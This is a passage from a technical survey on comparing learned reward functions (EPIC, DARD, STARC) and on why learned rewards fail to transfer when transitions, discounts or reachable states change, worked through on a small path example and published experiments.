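Let $R_1$ be the true reward and $R_2$ the learned one. Suppose somebody replaces policy $\pi_1$ with $\pi_2$ because the learned reward rates $\pi_2$ at least as highly, so $J_2(\pi_2) \geq J_2(\pi_1)$. The true loss is $J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2)$. In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues compare this loss with the range between the best and worst policies, because a loss of 0.9 is everything on the path but trivial in a task worth 1,000. They call a distance $d$ sound if there is a constant $U$ such that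 every replacement of this kind satisfies

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \leq U \cdot \bigl(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\bigr) \cdot d(R_1,R_2).$$

They call it complete if there is a positive constant $L$ such that, for any two rewards, some replacement of this kind satisfies

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \geq L \cdot \bigl(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\bigr) \cdot d(R_1,R_2).$$

A distance between rewards is sound if a small value guarantees a small worst-case regret, and complete if a large value implies that large regret is possible. The constants in these bounds may depend on the environment but not on the rewards. Soundness alone is easy to achieve. For example, a distance that equals 1 for any two non-identical rewards is sound but useless.

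### From two rewards to one number

The main methods all follow three steps. First, they reduce each reward to a canonical form, which removes shaping and sometimes redistribution. Second, they divide that form by its size, which removes positive scaling. Third, they measure the gap between the two results.

The earlier example with three actions in one state shows how this works. The true rewards are (1, 0.9, 0) and the learned ones are (1, 0, 0.9). With a single state, shaping can only add the same constant to every action, so subtracting the mean of 0.633 removes it. Both rewards then have size 0.779, and dividing by this gives

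$$(0.471,\ 0.342,\ -0.813) \qquad\text{and}\qquad (0.471,\ -0.813,\ 0.342).$$

The Euclidean distance between these is 1.63. Skalse and Abate halve it to get a scale from 0 to 1, which gives 0.82 here.

That is a large distance for two rewards with the same best action. It reflects the swapped order of the other two actions, since choosing the third over the second can lose 0.9 of a possible range of 1. The loss can be slightly larger when policies mix actions. The learned reward gives 0.9 both to the third action and to a policy that takes the first action 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. Under the true reward, the mixed policy is worth 0.99 and the third action is worth zero, so choosing the third action loses 0.99.

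The next table shows the results of the same method for the earlier edits of the path reward. The canonical form is the one with the smallest sum of squares, and the agent starts in A. Regrets are percentages of the range, which is 0.9.

| Edited reward | Distance | Worst regret over all pairs of policies | Regret of its optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped or doubled | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Built from $\Psi$ | 0.15 | 58% | 0% |
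| Bonus of 0.1 for reaching B | 0.17 | 53% | 0% |
| Penalty of 1 for each wait | 0.41 | 92% | 0% |
| Bonus of 0.5 for reaching B | 0.83 | 100% | 100% |
| Sign reversed | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The 92% comes from an agent that waits 47% of the time in A and otherwise walks. It earns 0.83 under the true reward but 0 under the reward with the penalty. An agent that shuttles between A and B forever also earns 0 with the penalty, so someone relying on that reward would have no reason to prefer the first agent.

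In every row of the table, the worst regret is between one and four times the distance. A smaller distance does not always mean a smaller worst regret, since the reward built from $\Psi$ is slightly closer to the original than the one with the small bonus but has a higher worst regret. The distance is also conservative for somebody with a perfect optimiser, who would lose nothing with any of the rewards in the first four rows, as the last column shows.

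### EPIC, a distance that ignores the transition law

Gleave and colleagues introduced the first of these distances, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), in 2020. Its canonical form is

$$C_{\text{EPIC}}(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\bigr],$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are independent draws from one fixed distribution over states and $A$ is a draw from a distribution over actions. Shaping with $\Phi$ raises the first term by $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. The next two terms contribute $-\gamma\Phi(s')$ and $+\Phi(s)$, and the leftover averages of $\Phi$ cancel with the help of the last term.

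The gap between two canonical forms is the Pearson distance $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is their correlation over steps drawn from a chosen coverage distribution. It is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for perfectly opposed ones. If the coverage distribution matches the distributions used in the canonical form, the Pearson distance equals half the Euclidean distance between the normalised forms, so EPIC also gives 0.82 in the three-action example.

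The EPIC formula does not use the transition law. Its averages include steps that are impossible in the training environment, because those steps might be possible in another one. Gleave and colleagues show why this helps with a small grid and two rewards that have the same optimal policy if every move succeeds. If the agent can slip, the optimal policy for one reward follows the top row to avoid a penalized cliff, but the optimal policy for the other does not. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, while comparing only policies trained without slipping could have made them look equivalent.

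They also prove a regret bound. If $\pi_1^*$ and $\pi_2^*$ are optimal for $R_1$ and $R_2$, then

$$J_1(\pi_1^*) - J_1(\pi_2^*) \leq \frac{16K}{1-\gamma}\,\lVert R_1 \rVert_2 \, D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2).$$

Here $K$ measures how much the coverage distribution underweights the steps that the two policies take. If at some moment a policy takes a step 20 times as often as the step appears in the coverage distribution, $K$ must be at least 20. With uniform coverage, $K$ is at most the number of conceivable steps under any transition law, so the bound also covers unseen environments. However, this bound is very loose. The path has 18 conceivable steps, and with $K = 18$ the bound rules out a total loss only for distances below about 0.001.

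The distance was more informative in practice than the bound suggests. Gleave and colleagues tested it in PointMaze, a simulated task where an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards using regression on the true reward values, preference comparisons, and two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward and a policy together. They then trained new policies on each reward in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. To measure distances, they used steps from a random policy and from a mixture of random and expert behaviour. Returns closer to zero are better.

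| Reward | EPIC distance, random steps | EPIC distance, mixed steps | True return, original maze | True return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, state only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, state and action | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
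| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Small distances corresponded to good policies in both mazes, except for Mirage, a reward built to break the method. EPIC was also fast. In a simpler task, an approximate version made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, while training policies on the rewards took about four hours.

### DARD and the problem of impossible steps

A learned reward has no reliable value for a step unlike anything in its training data. If a home robot's reward model has never seen the robot jump across a room, its score for such a jump is arbitrary, yet EPIC includes it in the averages. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which replaces the canonical form with

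$$C_{\text{DARD}}(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\bigr].$$

The formula is almost the same, except that $S'$ comes from the transition law after taking $A$ in $s$, and $S''$ after taking $A$ in $s'$. The averages therefore use mostly realistic steps. DARD removes shaping and scaling, as EPIC does, but requires a model of the environment, which may be learned.

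EPIC and DARD gave very different distances in a simulation where an agent has to avoid bouncing balls. A reward learned by regression trained a policy at least as good as one trained on the true reward, yet its distance from the true reward was 0.69 under EPIC and 0.03 under DARD. In Reacher, the robot-arm task, Wulfe and colleagues compared a regression reward whose policy earned 82 with a preference-based one whose policy earned only 33. EPIC placed the worse reward closer to the true reward, at 0.165 against 0.182. DARD ordered them correctly, but its distances of 0.050 and 0.064 gave little indication of how different the two policies would be.

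Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD works poorly when all the steps available from a state have nearly the same reward, as when a robot moves only a tiny distance at each step. DARD then mostly compares noise in the reward model. Errors in a learned model of the environment can also make different rewards look alike.

DARD also has theoretical problems. The last term of its formula pairs a state reached from $s$ with one reached from $s'$, and the step between them may be impossible. Skalse and colleagues give an example with three states that follow each other in a cycle whatever the agent does. Two rewards that agree on this cycle but differ on impossible steps rank all policies the same way, yet the DARD distance between them is positive. Wulfe and colleagues did not prove a regret bound, and the transformed reward may rank policies differently from the original.

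### STARC and bounds on both sides

Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) is a family of distances rather than a single formula. The canonical form can be any linear one that removes exactly shaping and successor redistribution. A common choice is value-adjusted levelling, the advantage function of a fixed policy. If $c$ is the canonical form, $n$ a measure of size and $m$ a measure of distance, then

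$$d(R_1,R_2) = m\left(\frac{c(R_1)}{n(c(R_1))},\ \frac{c(R_2)}{n(c(R_2))}\right),$$

and a canonical form of size 0 stays as it is. The functions $n$ and $m$ can be ordinary Euclidean length and distance, as in the worked examples.

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete, and is 0 exactly when two rewards order policies the same way. Soundness, the upper bound on regret, holds because two normalised rewards that nearly coincide give every policy nearly the same value. A policy with a high value under one reward therefore cannot be much worse than the alternatives under the second.

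The lower bound has a geometric explanation, which again treats each policy as a point given by its discounted visits. Each canonical reward defines a direction in which value rises. The set of all policies contains a small ball within the space the policies span, and we can cross this ball without changing the learned value. If the two rewards point in different directions, the crossing can still change the true value, by an amount that grows with the angle between them. The policies at the two ends of the crossing are the pair that completeness requires.

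Given this definition of regret, any other sound and complete distance must agree with STARC up to constant factors, so none can improve on it by more than those factors. These factors can still matter in practice, because the theorems don't guarantee that they are small. Even on the path, they allowed two edited rewards to swap order.

EPIC is not sound by this definition. For example, we can take the rewards $0.001R$ and $-0.001R$ on the path and add to both a reward of 1 for the impossible transition of waiting in A and arriving at G. This shared term dominates both canonical forms, so the EPIC distance is at most about 0.001, but the two rewards rank policies in opposite orders. Gleave and colleagues' bound still holds because it compares the loss with the size of the whole reward, including the part the agent can never collect, but the loss is total relative to what the agent could actually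 earn.

EPIC is not complete either. The earlier pair of rewards, which swap 1 and 0.5 between two next states, always rank policies the same way, but their EPIC distance is positive. Gleave and colleagues had already pointed out that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in arbitrary environments. For example, if rewards depend only on the state and the next state is random whatever the action, all policies earn the same, so errors in the reward don't matter.

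| Distance | What it removes | What it needs | Regret bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC (2020) | shaping, scale | reward values for any step, even impossible ones | upper bound relative to the size of the reward |
| DARD (2022) | shaping, scale | a transition model | none proved |
| STARC (2023) | shaping, redistribution, scale | samples from the transition law and the value of one fixed policy | upper and lower, relative to the range of returns |

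Whether EPIC's treatment of impossible steps is a fault depends on the intended use. If the agent might one day be able to go straight from A to G by waiting, the two rewards in the last example would agree on the best plan, and their small distance would be right. Skalse and colleagues extend EPIC's upper bound to all pairs of policies, with a single constant that holds for every transition law and starting distribution. They recommend computing a STARC distance with the transition law of the environment where the agent will run, which is the better choice if somebody can sample from that environment beforehand. For an unknown environment, a looser bound that holds in every environment may be more useful than a tight one for the wrong transition law.

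### How well the distances predict regret

To compare the three methods, Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount of 0.95. They drew pairs of random rewards and took 16 steps from one reward of each pair towards the other, so that the resulting 49,152 pairs included similar rewards as well as unrelated ones. For each pair, they measured the regret of using one reward's optimal policy under the other reward, in both directions, then divided by the range and averaged the two.

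With Euclidean length and distance throughout, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with value-adjusted levelling. Summing absolute values instead of squares raised the STARC correlation to 0.873.

They tested 223 measures, and the results show how much each step contributes. Normalising without the canonical form gave a correlation of 0.618. Using value-adjusted levelling without normalising gave only 0.146, presumably because the random rewards varied so much in scale. Removing redistribution mattered less than the theory might suggest. The highest correlation, 0.876, came from a version that removed only shaping but weighted each transition by its probability, which also makes impossible transitions irrelevant. EPIC improved to 0.823 with similar weighting.

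This experiment measured the regret of optimal policies, while the theorems are about the worst pair of policies. The two can differ greatly, as they did with the penalty for waiting. Random rewards are also unlike the rewards people design or learn, so the correlations are better evidence of how the methods rank than of how far to trust any of them in a given application.

### Low error on the data, high regret in use

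Developers usually judge a learned reward by its error on held-out data. Skalse and colleagues object that this measures accuracy only on that kind of data, and that optimising the reward changes which steps the agent takes.

In the path example, suppose waiting in A makes up 0.1% of the data, and the learned reward is perfect except that it gives 0.1 for each wait instead of 0. Its average error is only 0.0001. But under the learned reward, waiting forever is worth 1.0, more than the 0.9 for walking to the goal, so an agent that starts in A never leaves and gets a true return of 0 instead of 0.9.

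An error limit that holds at every step does bound the regret. If no reward value is off by more than $\delta$, the regret is at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$. An average error of $\varepsilon$ gives such a limit only through the rarest step. If that step makes up a fraction $p$ of the data, its error can be as large as $\varepsilon/p$, so the guarantee becomes

$$\text{regret} \leq \frac{2\varepsilon}{p\,(1-\gamma)}.$$

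With $p = 0.001$ and a discount of 0.9, guaranteeing a regret below 0.09 requires an average error below 0.0000045. A small enough error therefore guarantees low regret when the data cover every step, but no single error threshold is safe for all datasets. If some step never appears in the data, even an error of 0 does not guarantee low regret.

The penalty for moving away from a reference model, common in language-model training, doesn't remove the problem. Suppose that 0.1% of a reference model's answers to a prompt are bad, with a true reward of 0, and the rest have a true reward of 1. The learned reward is correct for the rest but is 11 for the bad answers. Its average error over the reference model's answers is only 0.011. With a penalty weight of 1, training multiplies the odds of a bad answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, according to the formula from the section on comparisons. The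 trained model then gives bad answers 96% of the time. A higher penalty weight would prevent this, but it would also reduce what the model can gain where the learned reward is correct.

Gleave and colleagues' Mirage reward shows the same effect in a trained agent. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot behind the wall, where it gives more reward than the goal does. Random behaviour rarely reaches that spot and expert behaviour almost never does, so the EPIC distance was 0.017 with random steps and 0.00005 with expert steps. Yet the policies trained on Mirage were among the worst in the table. The error showed up in the distance only when the steps came from a mixture of random and expert behaviour, which often got round the wall and then strayed from the goal.

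The adversarial methods failed in a less artificial way. The policies trained alongside their rewards did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards earned −27.3 and −30.7. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable for the steps the first policies took but not for those a new learner tries. A developer who tested only the first policies would have missed this problem.

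An estimated reward distance is thus only as reliable as the steps used to compute it. STARC's guarantees apply to the exact distance, which covers every state and action. An estimate from samples can miss a mirage, just as EPIC's did. Gleave and colleagues recommend a coverage distribution that includes all plausible steps and puts little weight on impossible ones.

### Using the distances on learned rewards

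Plausible steps can be a small fraction of the conceivable ones. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* gives the example of a 10×10 grid with at least 10,000 conceivable steps, of which an agent that moves one square at a time can take fewer than 400. Data from such an agent leave most of the terms in EPIC's averages undefined, and the paper finds that DARD is also sensitive to missing steps. It considers STARC's value functions to take too much computation, since estimating them can require about as much as the policy training that these distances are meant to avoid.

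Its alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, adds further averages to the canonical form to tolerate gaps in the data. In one experiment, the researchers inferred a reward from each agent's behaviour and used the distances to classify the agent by the nearest known rewards. Under the new distance, rewards from the same agent were more alike, and rewards from different agents less alike, than under the existing distances. Classifying agents is less demanding than certifying a reward as safe to optimise, because it only requires the order of the distances to be roughly right.

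Other researchers have used EPIC in training. *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) minimises it to match an agent's existing skills to a new task, and *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) adds an EPIC-based term to the loss when learning rewards. Coverage matters even more in training than in evaluation, because an optimiser searching for a reward with a small estimated distance can find one that is wrong only where there are no samples. Gleave and colleagues designed Mirage by hand to be wrong in this way.

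## Predicting what goes wrong when the environment changes

People often learn a reward in one environment to use it in another. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of drivers who demonstrate on a closed test track while the trained agent has to drive on city streets. A copied policy only repeats what the demonstrator did on the track, but a reward could define what the agent should aim for on the streets. However, the demonstrations don't fully determine the reward, and the remaining ambiguity is harmless only under the transition law and discount of the training environment.

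### Shaping computed with the old transition law

Suppose the true reward is $r(s,a)$ and a noisy demonstrator acts under a transition law $P_1$. The demonstrations identify the reward up to shaping, so the learner may return

$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P_1}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$$

for any potential $\Phi$. Somebody then trains an agent on $\hat r$ under another law, $P_2$. Shaping is harmless there only if it averages $\Phi(s')$ with $P_2$. Separating that harmless part from the rest gives

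$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \underbrace{\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P_2}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)}_{\text{harmless under } P_2} + \underbrace{\gamma\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{P_1}[\Phi(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{P_2}[\Phi(s')]\bigr)}_{\text{error}}.$$

In the new environment, the learned reward therefore ranks policies the same way as the true reward plus the error term. The error term is 0 for any action whose outcome probabilities have not changed, and for other actions it grows in proportion to $\Phi$.

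More data from $P_1$ cannot reduce the error, because every $\Phi$ fits those data equally well. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* credits this limit to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for models of people making repeated choices. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes the limit in terms of sensitivity. If changing the reward in some direction does not change the demonstrator's policy, no number of demonstrations can measure the reward in that direction. A learned reward transfers well only if the new environment depends mostly on directions that could be measured in the old one.

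In the path example, the earlier shaped reward with $\Phi(\text{B}) = 0.5$ works perfectly in training. In the new environment, the effects of "walk" and "wait" in A are swapped.

| Step | Old next state | New next state | True reward | Learned reward | Error term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, walk | B | A | 0 | 0.45 | +0.45 |
| A, wait | A | B | 0 | 0 | −0.45 |
| B, walk | G | G | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
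| B, back | A | A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

The agent now gets 0.45 for each step of walking on the spot, which is worth $0.45/0.1 = 4.5$ if it does so forever. Going to the goal is worth only 0.45 under the learned reward. The agent therefore stays in A and loses all of the 0.9 it could have earned. It would turn back even if it started in B, where nothing has changed.

With $\Phi(\text{A}) = 0$, the best policy stays the same after the exchange only if $\Phi(\text{B})$ lies between about −0.23 and 0.09. The agent walks on the spot if $\Phi(\text{B})$ is above that range and shuttles between A and B if it is below. The demonstrations do not constrain $\Phi(\text{B})$.

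The same shaping would have done no harm if the program had computed it from the state reached. If an engineer adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ in code, the agent receives 0.45 for arriving at B, whichever action leads there. After the exchange, it receives the 0.45 for waiting and nothing for walking on the spot, and the best policy is still to go to the goal. The two versions of the reward are identical in training, but a learned $\hat r(s,a)$ attaches the 0.45 to the action, which no longer leads to B.

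### Choosing one reward by convention

A common way to resolve the ambiguity is to add a rule, called a normalisation. Hao and colleagues choose an anchor policy and specify its average reward in every state, which leaves exactly one reward function that fits the demonstrations. Setting the reward of one action to 0 in every state is a special case.

On the path, assigning a reward of 0 to waiting and to going back happens to recover the true reward. Assigning 0 to walking instead gives −0.09 for waiting and −0.19 for going back, which are the optimal advantages. Both sets of rewards fit the data, but after the exchange in A, the second makes the agent walk on the spot forever.

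That failure is one case of a general problem, which arises whenever the learned reward equals the optimal advantages. Every action the demonstrator considered best then has a reward of 0, and every other action has a negative reward. Under any transition law and any discount, an agent can get a total reward of 0 by repeating the demonstrator's old choices, and it can never get more. Training on this reward is therefore no better than copying the policy.

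Economists have the same problem when they estimate firms' payoffs from past decisions and use the estimates to predict the effect of a new policy. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports that a normalisation does not bias predictions of what happens when a known amount is added to payoffs, but does bias predictions of what happens when the transition probabilities or the discount change. The path example is consistent with the first result. If each wait earns an extra 0.1 and nothing else changes, waiting forever is worth 1.0 under the true reward, more than the 0.9 for finishing, so the agent waits. Under the reward that sets walking to 0, each wait then earns 0.01, so the agent also waits.

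Even a known addition to the reward can cause problems when several agents respond to each other. The survey explains that changing one firm's payoffs changes its behaviour, and therefore its rivals' best responses. Each firm's environment includes its rivals' behaviour, so the transition law changes too.

*When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) warns that a prediction can look uniquely determined only because of the normalisation. For transfer to a new task, Hao and colleagues show that estimating the reward and solving the task jointly is less sensitive to first-stage errors than estimating the reward first and then solving the task. With unlimited data, however, both methods arrive at the same normalised reward. The regret bounds are for that reward, so they apply to the demonstrator's actual reward only if the normalisation is correct.

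### When the reward may depend on the next state

A learner that fits a reward $R(s,a,s')$ has even more freedom, because of successor redistribution. In the earlier example, an action leads to two states with probability one half each, and the rewards (1, 1) and (3, −1) both average 1. If the first outcome's probability falls to 0.2, the first pair still averages 1, but the second averages $0.2 \times 3 - 0.8 \times 1 = -0.2$, so the action's expected reward now depends on which pair the learner fitted.

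Skalse and colleagues prove that, for every state and action where the two laws differ, a reward that fits the training data perfectly can have any average under the new law. The rewards for the possible next states have to satisfy one equation to give the right average under the old probabilities and another to give the chosen average under the new ones. Because the two probability distributions differ, some set of rewards always satisfies both equations.

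Skalse and colleagues infer that no data source that leaves the reward ambiguous up to redistribution can guarantee transfer to a different environment, and this includes all three standard kinds of demonstrator. Skalse and Abate prove that the learned reward may have the wrong optimal policies under any transition law that differs from the training law, even if it differs for only one action in one state. Whatever the true reward is, the rewards that fit the data then include pairs that are as far apart as Skalse and Abate's distance measure allows, so the two rewards in such a pair order policies in essentially opposite ways.

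A single changed action is enough to make the agent fail, because its reward can outweigh everything else. On the slippery path, the earlier reward of 10 for slipping kept the agent from the goal. A reward of −1,000 fits data from the dry path equally well, but it makes the agent never try to leave A. In both cases the agent loses the 0.82 that the best policy would earn.

The result holds for arbitrarily small changes in the law, but small changes require extreme rewards. If the first outcome's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.49, lowering the average from 1 to −0.2 takes rewards of 61 and −59. With rewards of 3 and −1, the average would fall only to 0.96. Limiting the size of the rewards therefore gives some protection against small changes. The theorems don't cover this protection because they allow rewards of any size.

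Restricting the learner to $r(s,a)$ removes redistribution but, as shown earlier, not shaping. When walking and waiting in A swap outcomes, the errors for the two actions under $r(s,a)$ are always equal and opposite, since both come from the difference between $\Phi(\text{B})$ and $\Phi(\text{A})$. With $R(s,a,s')$, the learned rewards for the two new transitions could be any two numbers, because those transitions were impossible in training.

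Some changes in the law are also completely safe for $r(s,a)$. In an example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, the probability of moving to one of two states falls from 0.75 to 0.25, whatever the agent does. The error term is the same for every state and action, so it does not change the ordering of policies. But such laws are exceptions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed in 2023 that, without further restrictions on the rewards, learning from one demonstrator cannot guarantee exact transfer to all laws in a neighbourhood of the training law, however small.

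### How much depends on the learner's choice

These impossibility results concern the worst reward that fits the data, which a learning algorithm might not return. Suppose the learner is given the advantages on the path and returns the fitting reward with the smallest sum of squares. That reward is about −0.086 for walking in A, −0.096 for waiting, 0.029 for walking from B and −0.107 for going back. After the exchange in A, every step spent there has a negative reward, so the agent leaves for B and walks on to the goal. It loses nothing, unlike the agent trained on the advantages, which lost everything.

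But this rule succeeded only because the demonstrator wanted to reach the goal. If they had no interest in the goal and only disliked waiting and turning back, the advantages would be their true reward. The best policy after the exchange would then be to walk on the spot, and the agent that heads for the goal would lose 0.09. The two demonstrators behave identically on the original path, so no rule for choosing among the rewards that fit their behavior is right for both.

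Correct prior knowledge about the reward can help here too. Skalse and Abate give the example of knowing that the reward function rewards only a single transition, since shaping cannot turn one such function into another. They also sketch a probabilistic version, in which the true reward is probably simple and the algorithm prefers simple rewards, but leave specific results to later work.

### A guarantee for small changes

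We can't expect a reward learned in one environment to transfer exactly to another, but the regret may still be small if the new transition law is close to the old one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a regret bound of this kind for rewards $r(s,a)$ and agents with an entropy bonus.

They start from a link between regret and the distance between rewards. Let $d_P$ be the Euclidean distance between the true and learned rewards after subtracting whichever shaping term under the law $P$ brings them closest. The regret of training on the learned reward under $P$ then satisfies

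$$\text{regret} \leq \frac{d_P^2}{2\eta},$$

where $\eta$ is larger when the entropy bonus has more weight. Here regret includes the entropy bonus, and all values carry a factor of $1-\gamma$. The regret grows with the square of the distance because the agent's policy changes smoothly with the reward, and small deviations from the best policy cost very little. For instance, take a single choice between two actions whose true rewards differ by 1, at temperature 1. If the learned difference is 1.1, the agent loses about 0.001. If it is 1.2, the agent loses about 0.004.

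A similar inequality in the other direction, with a constant $\sigma$, implies that a reward that nearly explains the demonstrator is close to the true one apart from shaping. This holds only in the training environment, where the shaping terms use $P_1$. But the regret in the new environment depends on the distance after removing shaping terms that use $P_2$.

The principal angles between the two sets of shaping terms connect these distances. Take any shaping term under $P_1$ and find the closest shaping term under $P_2$. The sine of the largest principal angle, $\theta_{\max}$, is the largest fraction of such a term that can be left over. If $D$ is the greatest possible distance between two rewards in the allowed set, then

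$$d_{P_2} \leq d_{P_1} + D \sin\theta_{\max}.$$

Combining the three inequalities gives the bound. If the demonstrator's regret under the learned reward is at most $\hat\varepsilon$ in training, then

$$\text{regret under } P_2 \leq \frac{2}{\eta}\,\max\left\{\frac{2\hat\varepsilon}{\sigma},\; D^2\sin^2\theta_{\max}\right\}.$$

More data shrinks the first term in the braces, which comes from imperfect learning, but not the second, which comes from the change of environment.

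Anyone who knows or has estimated both transition laws can compute the angle with a standard matrix calculation before training an agent. The next table gives the angle for the path, with $\Phi(\text{G}) = 0$. Its last column gives the largest loss of true reward for an exact optimiser that starts in A, over all $r(s,a)$ that fit the demonstrations and have values between −1 and 1.

| Change to the path | Largest principal angle | Worst loss |
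|---|---|---|
| Walking from A fails 5% of the time | 1.3° | 0 |
| Walking from A fails half the time | 16° | 0.82 (everything) |
| Walk and wait in A exchanged | 56° | 0.90 (everything) |

The ranking by angle is sensible, but the bound is extremely loose. It requires every policy to visit every state a minimum fraction of the time. This condition fails on the path if the agent always starts in A, because an agent that waits never reaches B. Suppose half the runs start in B. With a temperature of 0.1, $\eta$ is then 0.00005 and $D$ is 4. For a path where walking fails 5% of the time, the bound allows a regret of about 330 even if the learner fits the demonstrator perfectly, although no policy can lose much more than 2 in these units.

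The constant for imperfect learning is worse. For the usual Shannon entropy, the guaranteed value of $\sigma$ contains the factor $\exp\bigl(-2R_{\max}/((1-\gamma)\alpha)\bigr)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest allowed reward and $\alpha$ the temperature. On the path this factor is $e^{-200}$, or about $10^{-87}$, so the slightest error in fitting the demonstrator makes the bound useless. The factor is this small, again, because a nearly deterministic demonstrator hardly ever makes informative mistakes. Using Tsallis entropy as the bonus instead avoids the exponential factor. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that their constants are for the worst case, and they do not know whether better ones are possible.

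If the new agent is an exact optimiser without an entropy bonus, a simpler bound from the same paper limits its regret to at most $2d_{P_2}$. This bound is linear in the distance and does not divide by the tiny $\eta$. With a perfect fit and the same limits on the reward, it guarantees that the agent loses less than 0.09 on the path, in the original units, as long as walking fails less than about once in 400 attempts. The demonstrator still needs an entropy bonus, because an exactly optimal one reveals too little for the learned reward to be close to the true one.

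The bounds are therefore most useful for comparing candidate environments. A larger angle suggests a larger loss, but neither bound gives a realistic estimate of its size.

### A changed discount

A reward can also fail in an environment with the same transition law if the new agent discounts differently. If the learned reward contains shaping with the discount $\gamma_1$ and the agent uses $\gamma_2$, removing the harmless part leaves an error of

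$$(\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')].$$

Suppose the learner on the path returns the reward with $\Phi(\text{B}) = -5$ and $\Phi(\text{A}) = 0$ at a discount of 0.9. Walking from A then gives −4.5 and waiting there gives 0, while walking from B gives 6 and going back gives 5. At a discount of 0.9, the plan to walk to the goal is worth $-4.5 + 0.9 \times 6 = 0.9$, the same as under the true reward. If the discount changes to 0.7, the plan is worth $-4.5 + 0.7 \times 6 = -0.3$. Waiting is still worth 0, so the agent waits forever and loses the true return of 0.7 it could have earned by walking to the goal.

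Computing the shaping from the state reached does not help this time, because the reward for arriving at B contains the old discount. Restricting the reward to $r(s,a)$ does not help either. Skalse and Abate prove that whenever the discount changes and actions influence the next state, the learned reward may have the wrong optimal policies. As with a new transition law, the rewards that fit include pairs that order policies in essentially opposite ways.

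Again, a small change alters the best policy only if the potential is large. Between 0.9 and 0.7, the best policy on the path stays the same for any $\Phi(\text{B})$ from −3.5 to about 3.6, if $\Phi(\text{A})$ is 0. Between 0.9 and 0.89 the safe range is far wider, but the demonstrations don't guarantee that the learned potential falls within it.

The reward that equals the optimal advantages avoids this failure on the path, because walking is the right choice at both discounts. In other tasks, a less patient agent should behave differently. Suppose each wait in A has a true reward of 0.15. At a discount of 0.9, the demonstrator waits forever, because that is worth 1.5, more than finishing. At 0.7, waiting forever is worth only 0.5, while finishing is worth 0.7. An agent trained at 0.7 on the advantages computed at 0.9 still waits, because that reward reproduces the old behaviour, and it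 loses 0.2.

### States that training never reached

A new environment may let the agent reach states that no policy could reach before, and the demonstrations contain no information about the rewards in those states. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the identification result to continuous states and actions, and finds that the ambiguity comes from shaping and from arbitrary changes to the reward in regions the demonstrator visits with probability 0. In a continuous environment, these regions can include places that the demonstrator could have reached but never does.

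Suppose the side street C from the earlier example opens, so that waiting in A now leads into C, where the agent can stay. The true reward in C is 0. If the learned reward there is 0.3 per step, staying forever is worth 3.0, and going there from A is worth 2.7. The agent prefers this to the 0.9 for reaching the goal, so it goes into C and gets no true reward. Any learned reward above 0.1 per step has the same effect.

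The value in C depends entirely on how the learning algorithm fills in rewards that the data don't determine. A table of rewards keeps its initial value for C, while a neural network extrapolates from similar-looking states. Skalse and colleagues therefore say that no guarantee is possible if the two environments have very different reachable states. Villin and colleagues design their estimator so that noise in the demonstrations cannot change the reward in directions that the data don't inform. This makes the result more stable, but the reward in those directions is still not evidence about what the demonstrator wants.

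Setting unknown rewards to a low value keeps the agent out of C, even when going there would be better. If the true reward in C is 0.3 per step and the learned reward there is 0, the agent walks to the goal for a return of 0.9 when it could have had 2.7.

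## Choosing data and assumptions so that the reward transfers

A reward learned from one noisy demonstrator can fail in a new environment because the demonstrations leave the potential undetermined. A learner can determine the potential by assuming something about the form of the reward or by observing the same demonstrator in more than one environment.

### Assuming that only the state matters

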